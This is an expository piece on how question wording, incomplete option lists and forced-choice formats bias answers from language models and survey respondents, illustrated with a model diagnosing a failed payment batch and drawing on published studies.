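To tell these cases apart, Huang needed a measure of each model's stance that didn't use yes-or-no answers. The models rated how acceptable each course was on numerical scales, in 24 variations of the request. The average difference between the ratings of the two courses gives a stance θ (theta) between −1 and +1, with 0 meaning a tie. Huang then fitted

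p+ = σ((θ + m)/s)

p− = σ((θ − m)/s)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the same function that turned log-odds into probabilities in the slot example. The number m is the distance by which the framing shifts the stance, and so measures how susceptible the model is. The number s measures how gradually its answers change as the stance moves away from a tie. When s is small, the model's answer switches abruptly.

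Suppose a model has m = 0.2 and s = 0.1. On a tied dilemma, where θ = 0, it favours breaking the rule 88% of the time under one wording and 12% under the other, so b = 0.76. On a dilemma where θ = 0.5, the figures are 99.9% and 95.3%, so b is only 0.05. The model is equally susceptible to wording in both cases, but its stance on the second dilemma is so firm that the wording barely changes its answers. Someone who tested it only on clear-cut dilemmas would wrongly call it robust.

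Huang found that the two wordings gave nearly the same answers on dilemmas where a model had a firm stance, and that the answers diverged most where the model was nearly evenly split. Tjuatja and colleagues saw a different pattern, but they worked with much older models and estimated uncertainty from the spread of the answers instead of from separate ratings.

The pulls all look close to zero, but the fit attributes this to different causes. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was near a tie on 17 of 18 dilemmas, so a pull toward a word had many chances to show. The fit put that pull, m, at −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09. This is decent evidence that the answer word doesn't sway the model, although the same model showed a verdict attachment of +0.22 with letters. Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three dilemmas, and the fit suggests that its firm stances hid sizeable pulls toward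 "no" and toward the first option. For Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, s was too small (0.03) for the fit to determine m with any precision.

If m and s describe a model and not just a set of dilemmas, they should predict its behaviour on new dilemmas. Huang tested this on Haiku 4.5 with ten new ones. The predicted word pull was −0.44 and the observed pull was −0.49. For position, the predicted pull was −0.37 and the observed pull was −0.32. Predictions for single dilemmas were weak, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and for position, reusing the old average would have done better. This weakness matters because a questioner acts on one answer, not on an average over ten.

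### What reasoning repaired

Letting a model reason reduced the largest pulls but did not remove them all. With an 8,000-token reasoning budget, Sonnet 4.5's apparent pull shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 and Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to −0.42. Opus 5's went from −0.32 without reasoning to −0.04 at the maximum setting.

Other models improved in only one respect. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost eliminated the position effect, from −0.13 to −0.02, but left the pull toward "no" at about −0.15. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22 as its reasoning setting rose. Its apparent pull hardly changed, so a simple comparison of polarities would not have shown the improvement. In GPT-5.4-mini, the apparent pull rose from +0.01 to +0.19 at the low setting, then fell to +0.11 at the high one.

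Asking a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will. At the low setting, Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of requests. Sonnet 4.6, with a budget of 8,000 tokens, typically used seven. A questioner that relies on reasoning to reduce a framing effect would have to check that the model did some.

### How far do the results reach?

Like "forbid" and "not allow", "approve" and "oppose" may not be exact opposites. A model that is neutral about a dilemma could sensibly answer no to both questions, and Huang's calculation would count this as a pull toward "no". Huang gives some evidence against this reading. If Sonnet 4.5 said no because it was neutral, it should also have declined both proposals when answering with letters, but it didn't. When models stated their decisions in their own words, they nearly always committed to one course. The design still doesn't rule out neutrality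 in every case.

The evidence is also narrower than the total of 1.35 million requests suggests. The main results cover only 18 dilemmas, because two others about veterinary cases triggered refusals, and repeating a dilemma thousands of times doesn't increase that number. After a stricter correction for the number of comparisons, 20 of the 23 configurations still showed at least one clear bias. The models may also have seen these well-known dilemmas in training.

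Hosted models can change while keeping the same name. Between June and August 2026, one measure of Sonnet 4.6's position effect roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while its apparent pull stayed at −0.273. The company says it does not update the weights behind a given name, so the cause was probably in the surrounding software, but Huang could not identify it. A questioner that measured its answering model's biases in June might have been using the wrong figures by August.

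Moral dilemmas are also a hard case, and wording may affect answers less on factual questions such as the one about the network. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (October 2026) offers some evidence for this. On arithmetic questions, it found a clear lean in only two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (4.5 percentage points) and GPT-5-mini (3.9 points), both toward "no". On moral questions where the prompt also stated an opinion, the largest shifts were 26.4 points for Sonnet and 22.8 for GPT-5-mini.

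According to the same work, averaging the two polarities, as z does, doesn't always fully remove a pull toward "yes". Suppose a model would accept a claim 95% of the time without any pull, and the pull adds 20 points under one wording and subtracts 20 under the other. The results would be 115% and 75%, but a share can't exceed 100%, so the average is 87.5% instead of 95%. Averaging removes a pull of this kind completely only if neither share is capped.

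### Questions that suggest their own answer

A question can also carry a premise. "Connections are timing out, so is the network at fault?" includes one piece of evidence and leaves out the rest. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, tested such questions on nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Domain experts set the correct answers to problems in law, medicine and finance, and the researchers then worded the question about each problem in many ways without changing the underlying facts. They used three levels of framing. At the root level, the question names a candidate answer. At the propositional level, a neutral question comes with a one-sided premise. The global level combines the two.

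The table applies the levels to the payment example and gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on the study's multiple-choice questions.

| Level | Payment example | Framing favours the correct answer | Framing favours a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Is it a network fault? | 84.4% | 34.3% |
| Propositional | What is the cause, given that connections are timing out? | 83.1% | 76.6% |
| Global | Given that connections are timing out, is it a network fault? | 87.4% | 39.3% |

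Naming a wrong answer caused most of the drop in accuracy, and adding a premise to it made little further difference. Larger models were less affected. At the root level, the gap between the two directions was 50 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 6 points for the 70-billion version. It is puzzling that accuracy across the nine models was higher with a misleading premise and a neutral question (67% to 85%) than with a neutral question alone (55% to 62%). The premises may also have contained useful hints, so the small effect at this level doesn't prove that one-sided evidence is harmless.

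The levels are harder to separate for yes-or-no questions, because these always name a candidate. Kim and colleagues therefore compared accuracy across all the versions of each problem. The models answered 52% to 61% of the individual yes-or-no questions correctly, but no model got every version of even one problem right. Even a model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would meet this standard on only about half of the problems, because each problem had about 63 yes-or-no versions. With multiple choice, where each problem had about half as many versions, the models got every version right on 1.4% to 35.2% of the problems.

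The models answered without reasoning first, so the figures may overstate the problem for a stronger model that does reason first. The effect was also small in a separate test in which GPT-4.1 mini carried out household tasks in a robot simulator. The model completed 55% of a task on average when the framing favoured the correct interpretation and 52% when the framing favoured a wrong one.

A weaker questioner is especially likely to name a wrong answer because it usually builds its questions around its own best guess. Haiku did this when it asked Opus whether its own approach to step 3 was correct. The small model with the failed payment batch would do the same by asking "Is it a network fault?", while "What is the cause?" would let the other model name the certificate.

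## What happens when the right answer is missing from the list?

The small model left the expired certificate off its list because it had not considered that possibility. This makes the certificate an omitted option, an answer the respondent would have given but can't find among the choices. The questioner depends on the answering model to point out the omission, and surveys of people give little reason to expect that it will.

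### People stay inside the list

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll taken after the 2008 US presidential election, which asked people which one issue had mattered most in deciding how they voted. Some people heard a list of five issues and could name another, while others got no list. The economy was chosen by 58% of the people who heard the list and named by 35% of those who didn't. Only 8% of the people with a list gave an answer outside the five, compared with 43% of the people without one. About a third of the people with a list therefore seem to have replaced an issue of their own with one they had just heard.

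Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tested a poor list of options in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*, a 1987 article in *Science*. They asked half of a sample of Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. The other half heard four problems that few people would have named (the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution) and were invited to name a different one if they preferred. Only about 2% of answers to the open question were among the four, compared with 60% of answers from people who heard the list.

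Their second experiment, on the invention of the computer, showed a weakness of open questions. When people were asked about the most important national or world events or changes of the past 50 years, about 1% named the computer unprompted, while about 30% picked it when it was one of five options. The wording of an open question can therefore also steer people away from an answer.

Schuman (2008), in *Method and Meaning in Polls and Surveys*, concluded that both open and closed questions often constrain answers. But Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, found in an experiment that answers to open questions do, on balance, reflect the concerns that matter to people.

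Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response alternatives*, give several reasons for the gap between answers to open and closed questions. Recognising an answer on a list is easier than recalling one for an open question. People also leave out of an open answer whatever seems too obvious to mention, or whatever they aren't sure the interviewer wants. These reasons suggest that under-reporting in the open version explains some of the difference. But people are unlikely to report an opinion that the list omits, even if the list includes "other", which they rarely use.

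How broadly an option is worded also matters. In January 2002, Pew Research Center asked half of a sample whether it was more important for President Bush to focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and 33% chose domestic policy while 52% chose the war on terrorism. Fighting terrorism abroad is part of foreign policy, so the broader option in a sense included it, but many people evidently did not read it that way. Similarly, an answering model may not count an expired certificate as a "network fault", or it may count it as one and choose that option.

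### What the questioner sees

Suppose the answering model can consider any cause and assigns a probability of 60% to an expired certificate, 20% to a database lock, 12% to a network fault and 8% to bad input. The small model's list omits the certificate. The simplest assumption is that the other three keep their proportions, so we divide each of them by the remaining 40%. The table also shows the alternative assumption that the certificate's entire 60% goes to the option most similar to it.

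| Cause | With the certificate listed | Omitted, the rest rescaled | Omitted, its share goes to "network fault" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired certificate | 60% | not listed | not listed |
| Database lock | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Network fault | 12% | 30% | 72% |
| Bad input | 8% | 20% | 8% |

If the questioner can see the probabilities, it sees 50%, 30% and 20% after rescaling. This looks like an ordinary answer from a model that leans towards a database lock but isn't very sure. Nothing in it shows that the right answer was missing from the list. A model that gave the certificate no probability could produce the same three numbers, and so could one that gave it 99%, as long as it split the last 1% in the same proportions. If the questioner sees only the most probable option, it sees "database lock" in all three cases.

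Rescaling is exact if the model reads all four options and software then discards the certificate's probability, because the software itself rescales the rest. If the certificate was never on the list, the model reads a different prompt and may weigh the remaining options differently, so rescaling may not describe the result well.

Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested this on three decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Each list contained two or more correct options, such as two tools that a task required. Munot removed the correct option that the model had rated highest, then compared the rescaled probability of the next correct option with the probability the model gave it on the shortened list. The two differed by 0.01 to 0.13 on average, depending on the model and dataset. Munot also cites Li and Chen (2026), who found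 that rescaling predicts a model's overall accuracy after options are removed. Rescaling therefore works fairly well for averages, but it can be less accurate for the single list a questioner acts on, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average.

Rescaling is a poor model when the omitted answer closely resembles one of the options. It relies on an assumption economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In their standard counterexample, a commuter chooses between a car, a red bus and a blue bus. If the red bus is withdrawn, most of its passengers will take the blue one. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a biology exam question that asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The answer is a fetus. Without that option, "an embryo" becomes attractive because it is the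 stage just before. A zygote, the single cell at the very start, gains much less appeal.

An expired certificate likewise resembles a network fault more than bad input. In the last column of the table, "network fault" wins with 72%, and the questioner gets a confident answer where rescaling would have given a hesitant one. The truth may lie in between, with a fraction r of the certificate's share going straight to "network fault" and the rest spreading in proportion. "Network fault" then receives 30 + 42r percent and "database lock" 50 − 30r percent. "Network fault" leads once r is above about 0.28, so a fairly modest resemblance is enough to change the pick. Here the change might even help, because someone who tests the network connections could well run into the certificate error, while someone who inspects the database probably would not.

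### Do models object to a bad list?

An answering model with a strong view could refuse to choose. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models questions with two wrong options, such as "0 + 0" with the choices 1 and 4, and told them to respond only with A or B. They counted a response as a success if the model pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct answer. On simple additions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 99% of the time when the prompt warned that the answer might not be among the options, and 0.1% of the time when it didn't. GPT-4o succeeded less than 1% of the time even with the warning, though it was always right when one of the two options was correct.

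Two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, still picked an option when the choices for an arithmetic problem were random nouns such as "chair" and "apple". None of these could pass for an answer, so the models were presumably following the instruction to pick a letter. Training may encourage this. Without a warning that the right answer might be missing, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B objected 99% of the time, but the version trained on human preferences objected only 16% of the time. The effect differs between models, though. DeepSeekMath-7B's objection rate fell from 92% to 12% after instruction training, then rose to 100% after preference training. Góral and colleagues also tested people, who showed a similar tendency to follow the instruction.

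These were 2024 models, and the prompt gave them no permitted way to object. Adding "none of the above" to the list provides one. Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU, the exam benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell from 90.8% to 65.7% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 90.1% to 60.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the phrase replaced a wrong option, scores stayed close to the originals, so the models evidently struggled only when they had to choose it. Students also find such questions harder. Their average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 in an earlier study that Tam and colleagues cite.

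Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, found that models lost an average of 57% of their original accuracy with the wording "none of the other answers". GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 66% to 9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Models trained to reason lost less. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, fell from 89% to 65%. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar difference on 68 clinician-checked medical questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 93% to 84%, while Llama-3.3-70B, a non-reasoning model, fell from 81% to 43%.

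Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the losses as a sign that models rely on memory. A model that has seen a question before may recall which words go with it, but this doesn't help when those words are gone. Memory alone doesn't explain a score below chance, since a model that was only guessing would pick "none" about a quarter of the time. The researchers suggest that models have learned from exams that "none of the others" is seldom correct. Avoiding that option causes few errors in an exam written by experts, but it causes more when the questioner knows less than the model answering, because the list is then more likely to omit the right answer.

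Tam and colleagues found smaller losses in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics question and then see that it isn't on the list, but in ethics it has to compare the options with one another, and the best of a bad set may still look good. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) gives this explanation in its title. It replaced the correct options with meaningless tokens and told GPT-4o that it could respond "no answer", which the model did on about 60% of the questions.

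### How newer models do

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, ran a stricter test on more recent models. They took 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options, removed the correct one, and let the model either pick an option or write "ABSTAIN". In the prompt, they told the model to abstain if no option was valid and said it would lose a point for a wrong pick. They then looked separately at the questions that each model had answered correctly every time in the original form, where a wrong pick is hard to attribute to ignorance.

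| Model and subject | Accuracy with the correct option listed | Wrong picks after its removal | Wrong picks on questions it had always got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, mathematics | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5, mathematics | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, mathematics | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, mathematics | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, mathematics | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |
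| GPT-5-mini, several subjects | 94.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |

GPT-5-mini did much worse on 340 questions from several subjects than on mathematics. Kim and Jung warn that this is not a controlled comparison, because the second set was smaller and its lists had fewer options. Still, Tam and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. Diagnosing a failed payment batch also involves weighing possible causes more than calculating, so the last row is probably a better guide to it than the others.

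The size of the penalty for a wrong pick had almost no effect on how often GPT-5-mini picked wrongly. A correct pick earned 4 points, abstaining scored 0, and a wrong pick lost 0.5, 1 or 2 points. Under these penalties, picking an option beats abstaining on average only when the option's chance of being correct is above 11%, 20% or 33%, respectively. Yet on questions the model had always got right, its rate of wrong picks was 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2%. Either the model did not take the penalty into account, or its confidence in an option was seldom between 11% and 33%, where the size of the penalty would change the better choice.

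Saying plainly that the list might contain no valid answer helped more. Gemini 3.0 Flash made wrong picks on 31.2% of the questions it had always got right when the prompt gave only the scoring rule, and on 9.1% when it also told the model to abstain if no option was valid. A questioner can add such a sentence to any list at almost no cost. (This is a different permission from "don't know", because a model that rejects a list may know the answer perfectly well.)

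Results with an explicit "none of the above" option vary a lot between tasks. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) used selection problems, some of which had no solution. When "none of the above" was correct, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3%. None of them ever chose it when a solution existed. In this test, a "none" from the answering model would therefore always have been right, but any other answer would have been little evidence that a solution existed. In *DialToM* (2026), where models forecast how a conversation will continue, they chose "none" 53% to 99% of the time when it was correct. They also did not simply choose it by default. Mistral Nemo, a small model, chose it correctly in 73% to 86% of cases and wrongly in 4% to 11%.

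A correct "none" can still rest on bad reasoning. *RealFin* (2026) removed necessary information from finance questions and checked the models' explanations as well as their choices. Several models, including GPT-OSS-120B, chose "none of the above" on more than 85% of the English questions, but their explanations identified the problem in only 8% to 30%. A fixed-option answer leaves out the explanation, which is the part a questioner could use to find out what is wrong with its list.

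*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found that the confidence of six models that answer questions about videos hardly dropped when the right answer was missing. The models usually gave "None of the above" a probability close to zero, even when it was correct. Munot also gave the decision models lists without a correct option. Two of the three, Jev and Liquid d1, answered every one, with an average confidence of 0.49 to 0.87. A questioner that rejects answers below some confidence level would therefore still accept many answers to such lists.

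Training can make a model choose "none of the above" more often when it is correct, but can also lower accuracy when another option is correct. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions where "none of the above" was sometimes the correct answer and sometimes a wrong option. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none" was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. Part of the gain seems to come from the model choosing "none" more often in general. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the questioner's lists are incomplete.

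### What the options tell the respondent

A list also gives the respondent information. Schwarz and Hippler describe a survey in which 132 people reported how long they watched television each day. One scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". On the first scale, 16.2% of people reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% on the second.

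People don't usually keep count of the hours they spend watching television, so they have to estimate. They seem to assume that the researcher knows the subject and has put typical behaviour near the middle of the scale, and they place themselves accordingly. The effect disappeared when people could refresh their memories, for instance by looking through a programme guide. As with position effects in models, the form of the question mattered most when the respondent had little other information.

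Schwarz and Hippler explain this by the norms of ordinary conversation. People expect what others tell them to be relevant and informative, and respondents expect the same of questionnaires. They therefore treat the details of a question as clues to its meaning, even details the researcher may have chosen without much thought. In one German survey, people rated their success in life on an 11-point scale. When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a value from 0 to 5, but when it ran from −5 to +5, only 13% chose the equivalent values. People took "not at all successful" to mean an absence of success when it was labeled 0, and failure when it was labeled −5.

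The scale can also mislead whoever reads the answers. Experienced physicians were more likely to consider a symptom occurring "twice a week" serious if the patient had reported it on a scale of low frequencies. A questioner that writes its own scale may similarly read an answer as high or low against a range it made up.

By the same norms, an answering model might infer from the small model's list that the certificate has been ruled out, since a competent colleague who asks whether the cause is a database lock, a network fault or bad input has presumably checked it already. If the answering model assumes so, it should set the certificate's 60% aside and rescale the rest in proportion, which gives the 50%, 30% and 20% in the table. Rescaling is the right response to "given that it's one of these three, which is most likely?" If the model reads the question as "which of these is closest to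 the truth?", it should pick "network fault". Both readings are reasonable, and nobody can tell from the pick alone which one the model adopted.

A simple experiment could test whether models take cues from a scale as people do. A researcher could give a model the same incomplete logs in two versions of a question about how many payments failed, with answer ranges that start at 10 in one version and at 1,000 in the other. If the model treats the questioner's choice of ranges as evidence of the likely number, it would report more failures on the second scale, as with the television hours.

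There is better evidence that models use the content of the options. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) showed models only the answer options from 11,990 four-option questions in a Ukrainian examination for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the correct option 38.3% of the time, against 25% by chance. Ovcharov then removed the questions that Haiku could often guess, which left 8,128. On these, Haiku fell to 20.4%, but GPT-5.6, also shown only the options, picked the correct one 51.5% of the time.

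Memorization doesn't seem to explain this, since Ovcharov's tests found no sign that the models could recall the published questions. A preference for certain answer letters doesn't seem to explain it either, because GPT-5.6 kept a lead of about 26 points after a correction for position. Someone who knows the law can often spot the wrong options by their wording. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of the options are "minor everyday transactions", which is a legal phrase, and "various everyday transactions", which is not. After the correction, most of the 18 models that Ovcharov tested gained at most about 3 points from such clues, while four, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gained at least 8.

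The clues exist only when the options are meaningful by themselves. On LEXam, another set of law questions, the options are labels such as "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question. Models that saw only these options scored no better than chance.

A model that picks the true-sounding option will do well on an exam, because that option is usually correct. When the questioner writes its own list, an option can be true without answering the question. Suppose the small model writes its options as full statements, and one of them is "a record was locked at 2:04". The logs may show that this happened, even though the lock had nothing to do with the failure. A model that picks the option it recognises as true would then choose the lock, and the small model would wrongly conclude that the lock caused the failure.

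## What happens when the model may not say that it does not know?

Suppose a payment batch failed and the logs end an hour before the failure. The answering model can't tell what went wrong, but it still has to pick "database lock", "network fault" or "bad input". This is a forced choice, a format that allows no "don't know", "none of these" or middle answer.

A forced choice prevents the respondent from rejecting the list, and also from saying "don't know", giving a middle answer or refusing to answer. "Don't know" means that the respondent lacks information. A middle answer expresses a judgment, such as that a lock and a network fault are equally likely, or a neutral position on a policy. A refusal indicates neither, since someone who declines to answer may have a firm view.

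People sometimes answer "don't know" even when they don't lack knowledge. *Scale-Sensitive Response Behavior* lists explanations that Krosnick and Fabrigar gave for this in 1997. Some people are neutral or ambivalent and find no middle option, some don't understand the question or the points on the scale, and some are satisficing.

### Opinions about laws nobody has heard of

Around 1980 George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, asked people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which he had invented, should be repealed. About a third gave a firm opinion, according to the university's *Vanity Fair* (2019). Schuman and Presser asked about two real bills so obscure that hardly anyone could have known of them. Kalton and Schuman report that 30% of people expressed an opinion when the question offered only substantive answers, and 10% or less when it also offered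 "no opinion". At least two thirds of the opinions given in the first case therefore depended on the absence of a "no opinion" option.

On ordinary topics, Schuman and Presser used a stronger filter by first asking people whether they had an opinion at all. This typically raised the share who said they had none by 20 to 25 percentage points. Among those who still answered, the balance of opinion was mostly unchanged, but in some cases opinions were related to each other differently.

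The evidence from invented issues doesn't fit well with the political scientist Philip Converse's comparison of such answers to flipping a mental coin. Answers about Schuman and Presser's obscure bills correlated with people's confidence in the government, and some people's remarks showed they had worked out what the bill might be about. In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) asked a British sample about non-existent policies. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion, while people who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to. Respondents seemed to guess what the question meant and then answer in line with their party loyalties.

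An answering model could do something similar. If the small model asks whether error code 7731 points to a lock or a network fault, and no such code exists, the answering model may pick whatever a code like that would usually mean. The choice would be sensible and would usually stay the same, so repeating the question wouldn't expose the mistake.

### Does a "don't know" option let people off too easily?

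Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, reviews evidence that offering a "no opinion" option keeps meaningless answers out of survey data less well than expected, though many survey experts had recommended it for that purpose. Offering the option did not make answers more reliable, and when interviewers pressed people who had chosen it, they gave views that were valid and predicted other things about them. Ignorance alone would not explain why people also chose "no opinion" more often late in a questionnaire, when their motivation was flagging, and less often when the survey had a prestigious sponsor.

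Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, tested the effect of offering a "no opinion" option in nine experiments within three household surveys. The option attracted mostly people with the weakest cognitive skills, measured by education. The researchers concluded that it encourages satisficing, because it lets people who have an opinion, or could form one, skip the work of reporting it. Many survey organisations now leave the option out.

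Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, ran an online split-ballot experiment on 4,810 Americans. Everyone answered eight policy questions with "support" or "oppose", and a random half could also choose "don't know". Both groups were told once, at the start, that they could skip any question. People without the "don't know" option skipped 10 times in 19,240 answers, or 0.05%. Among those who had it, 15% of answers were "don't know" or skips, and the share of "don't know" reached 38.5% on the estate tax. Permission to skip was evidently no substitute for an option on the list. One respondent wrote in to complain about having to take a side on the estate tax after answering "don't know", and said the second answer should count as invalid.

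When people could choose "don't know", the remaining answers were more confident, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien argue that there would be no reason for this if the option merely attracted lazy respondents. This isn't quite decisive, since people who avoid thinking about a question may also be less sure of their answers. The effect on the balance of opinion supports their case more directly, at least for some people, because random guesses would move the result toward an even split. Among those who knew least about politics, opinion on the estate tax was split almost evenly when they had to choose, but only 39% wanted to keep the tax when those who didn't know could drop out.

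Across all eight questions and all respondents, though, the option moved the balance by only about 1 point, which could be chance. The well informed hardly moved at all, and even among the least informed, three questions did not show the expected shift. Both sides therefore seem to be right, but about different people. Pollsters can tolerate this because a fair number of guesses may not distort an average over thousands of people very much. The small model asks once and acts on the answer, so it has more reason to offer "don't know", even if that loses a few answers that would have been right.

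### How guesses pass for knowledge

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among K options on the rest. The share it gets right is then

k + (1 − k)/K

With four options and k = 40%, the formula gives 40% + 60%/4 = 55%. A score of 55% on four-option questions therefore implies that the model knows only 40% of the answers. On yes-or-no questions, the same score would imply that it knows 10%.

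The next table shows results for 100 such questions with a "don't know" option added. In the third row, the model chooses that option on 80% of the questions it can't answer and 10% of those it can. In the last row, it chooses "don't know" on half the questions it can answer, which is the danger Krosnick and colleagues warn of.

| Use of "don't know" | Picks | Correct picks | Share of picks that are correct |
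|---|---|---|---|
| Not offered | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| Used exactly when the model doesn't know | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Used on 80% of unknown and 10% of known | 48 | 39 | 81% |
| Used on 80% of unknown and 50% of known | 32 | 23 | 72% |

Even in the last row, an answer the model picks is more likely to be correct than under forced choice. But the questioner gets only 23 correct answers instead of 55, so whether to let the model say it does not know depends on how much harm acting on a wrong answer would do.

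The formula assumes that a model guesses evenly among the options when it doesn't know the answer, and often it doesn't. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers and can rule out two wrong options on each remaining question. It guesses right half the time and scores 70%, which the formula converts to knowing 60%. Position effects cause a similar error. If the same model instead picks the first option whenever it doesn't know, and the right answer comes first on half of those questions, it also scores 70%. If the right answer never comes first on them, it scores 40%, which the formula converts to 20%. Exam writers can avoid this by spreading the right answers evenly over the positions, but a questioner can't, because it doesn't know which option is right and may well put the one it favours first. A tempting wrong option can even make the result negative. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9% when the right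 answer was "none of the other answers", which would mean that it knew −21% of the answers.

In a survey experiment from March 2017, the choice of wrong options affected the share of correct answers more than the choice between an open and a closed question. The researchers asked 1,961 American adults the same questions about national politics, mainly the Supreme Court, but varied the answer options. For the name of the chief justice, John Roberts, the hard wrong options were two former chief justices and two men who had served on the court with him, while the easy ones were people who had never been prominent in public life. Offering five options instead of three lowered the share of correct answers by 12 points, and making the wrong options hard lowered it by 24. Compared with an open question, three options with easy wrong answers raised the share by 35 points, while five options with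 hard wrong answers raised it by only 6.

Depending on the lists, the same survey suggests that people know 39% or 68% of the answers. If we take the first figure to come from five options and the second from three, the formula turns them into about 24% and 52%, so the gap barely shrinks. (All the lists also included "don't know", so fewer people will have guessed than the formula assumes.)

A weak questioner is likely to write easy lists by accident. If the small model can think of only one plausible cause and fills the rest of the list with options like "solar flare" and "broken keyboard", the answering model will pick the plausible one with great confidence, even if it knows nothing about the failure.

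### What models did when nobody made them choose

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents can agree or disagree, strongly or not, but can't be neutral. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 works that gave the test to language models, 10 of which used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

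In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out. They showed ten models each statement with its four options and asked for an opinion. Zephyr, a small open model, and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer. The fourth GPT model gave one valid answer. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, did not pick an option for about a quarter of the statements.

The researchers then read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, usually because it was an AI, but only 6 were outright refusals. In 63 the model argued for both sides, which is closer to a middle answer, and in 22 it argued for one side while disclaiming any opinion. A questioner that received only "no answer" each time would miss the 22 in which the model leaned one way.

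The researchers tried four instructions to force the models to choose a label, ranging from "Only answer with the label" to a claim that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. Mistral 7B v0.1 always complied. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but not when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. GPT-4 hardly ever complied. Many scoring programs read off the probabilities of the four labels, and such a program would still have reported an opinion for GPT-4.

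Next, Röttger and colleagues removed the answer options. They asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral to write about each statement, for example in a blog post, and GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing or disagreeing with the statement. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

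This last experiment changed the answer list and the setting, but it did not test letting models abstain, because the free-text prompts still required a clear stance. All 42 reversals went from agreement to disagreement, which suggests a general effect of the format more than separate changes of opinion. The two "agree" options came last in the multiple-choice prompt, and Rupprecht and colleagues later found that models favour the end of a list, so position may partly explain the reversals.

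### "Don't know" and the middle option in later models

These were early chat models. Newer ones may take sides more readily, as the models in Huang's experiment did when they answered in their own words. But in their 2025 work, Rupprecht and colleagues still had to tell models released in 2024 "You must pick one of the answer options", because the models rarely returned a valid label without such an instruction.

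The study normally included "don't know" among the answer options, and one of its changes was to remove it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Phi-3.5 hardly changed their answers. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B shifted slightly towards the middle of the scale, which may have served as a substitute for "don't know". If the middle option were removed too, such a model would have to take a side, and its answer would not show that it would otherwise have avoided doing so.

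Adding a middle option had a larger effect. When a four-point scale became a five-point one, every model's answers moved towards the centre. On eleven-point scales, all but the smallest model chose the midpoint significantly more often than any other value. People responded similarly in the experiments that Kalton and Schuman review, where an explicit middle option raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 20 points in one series and by 15 to 49 in another.

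If the new neutral answers come evenly from both sides, the balance between for and against stays the same. This happened in Presser and Schuman's experiments, but not in two of the three comparable ones by Kalton and colleagues. Leaving out the middle option can therefore change which side appears to be ahead.

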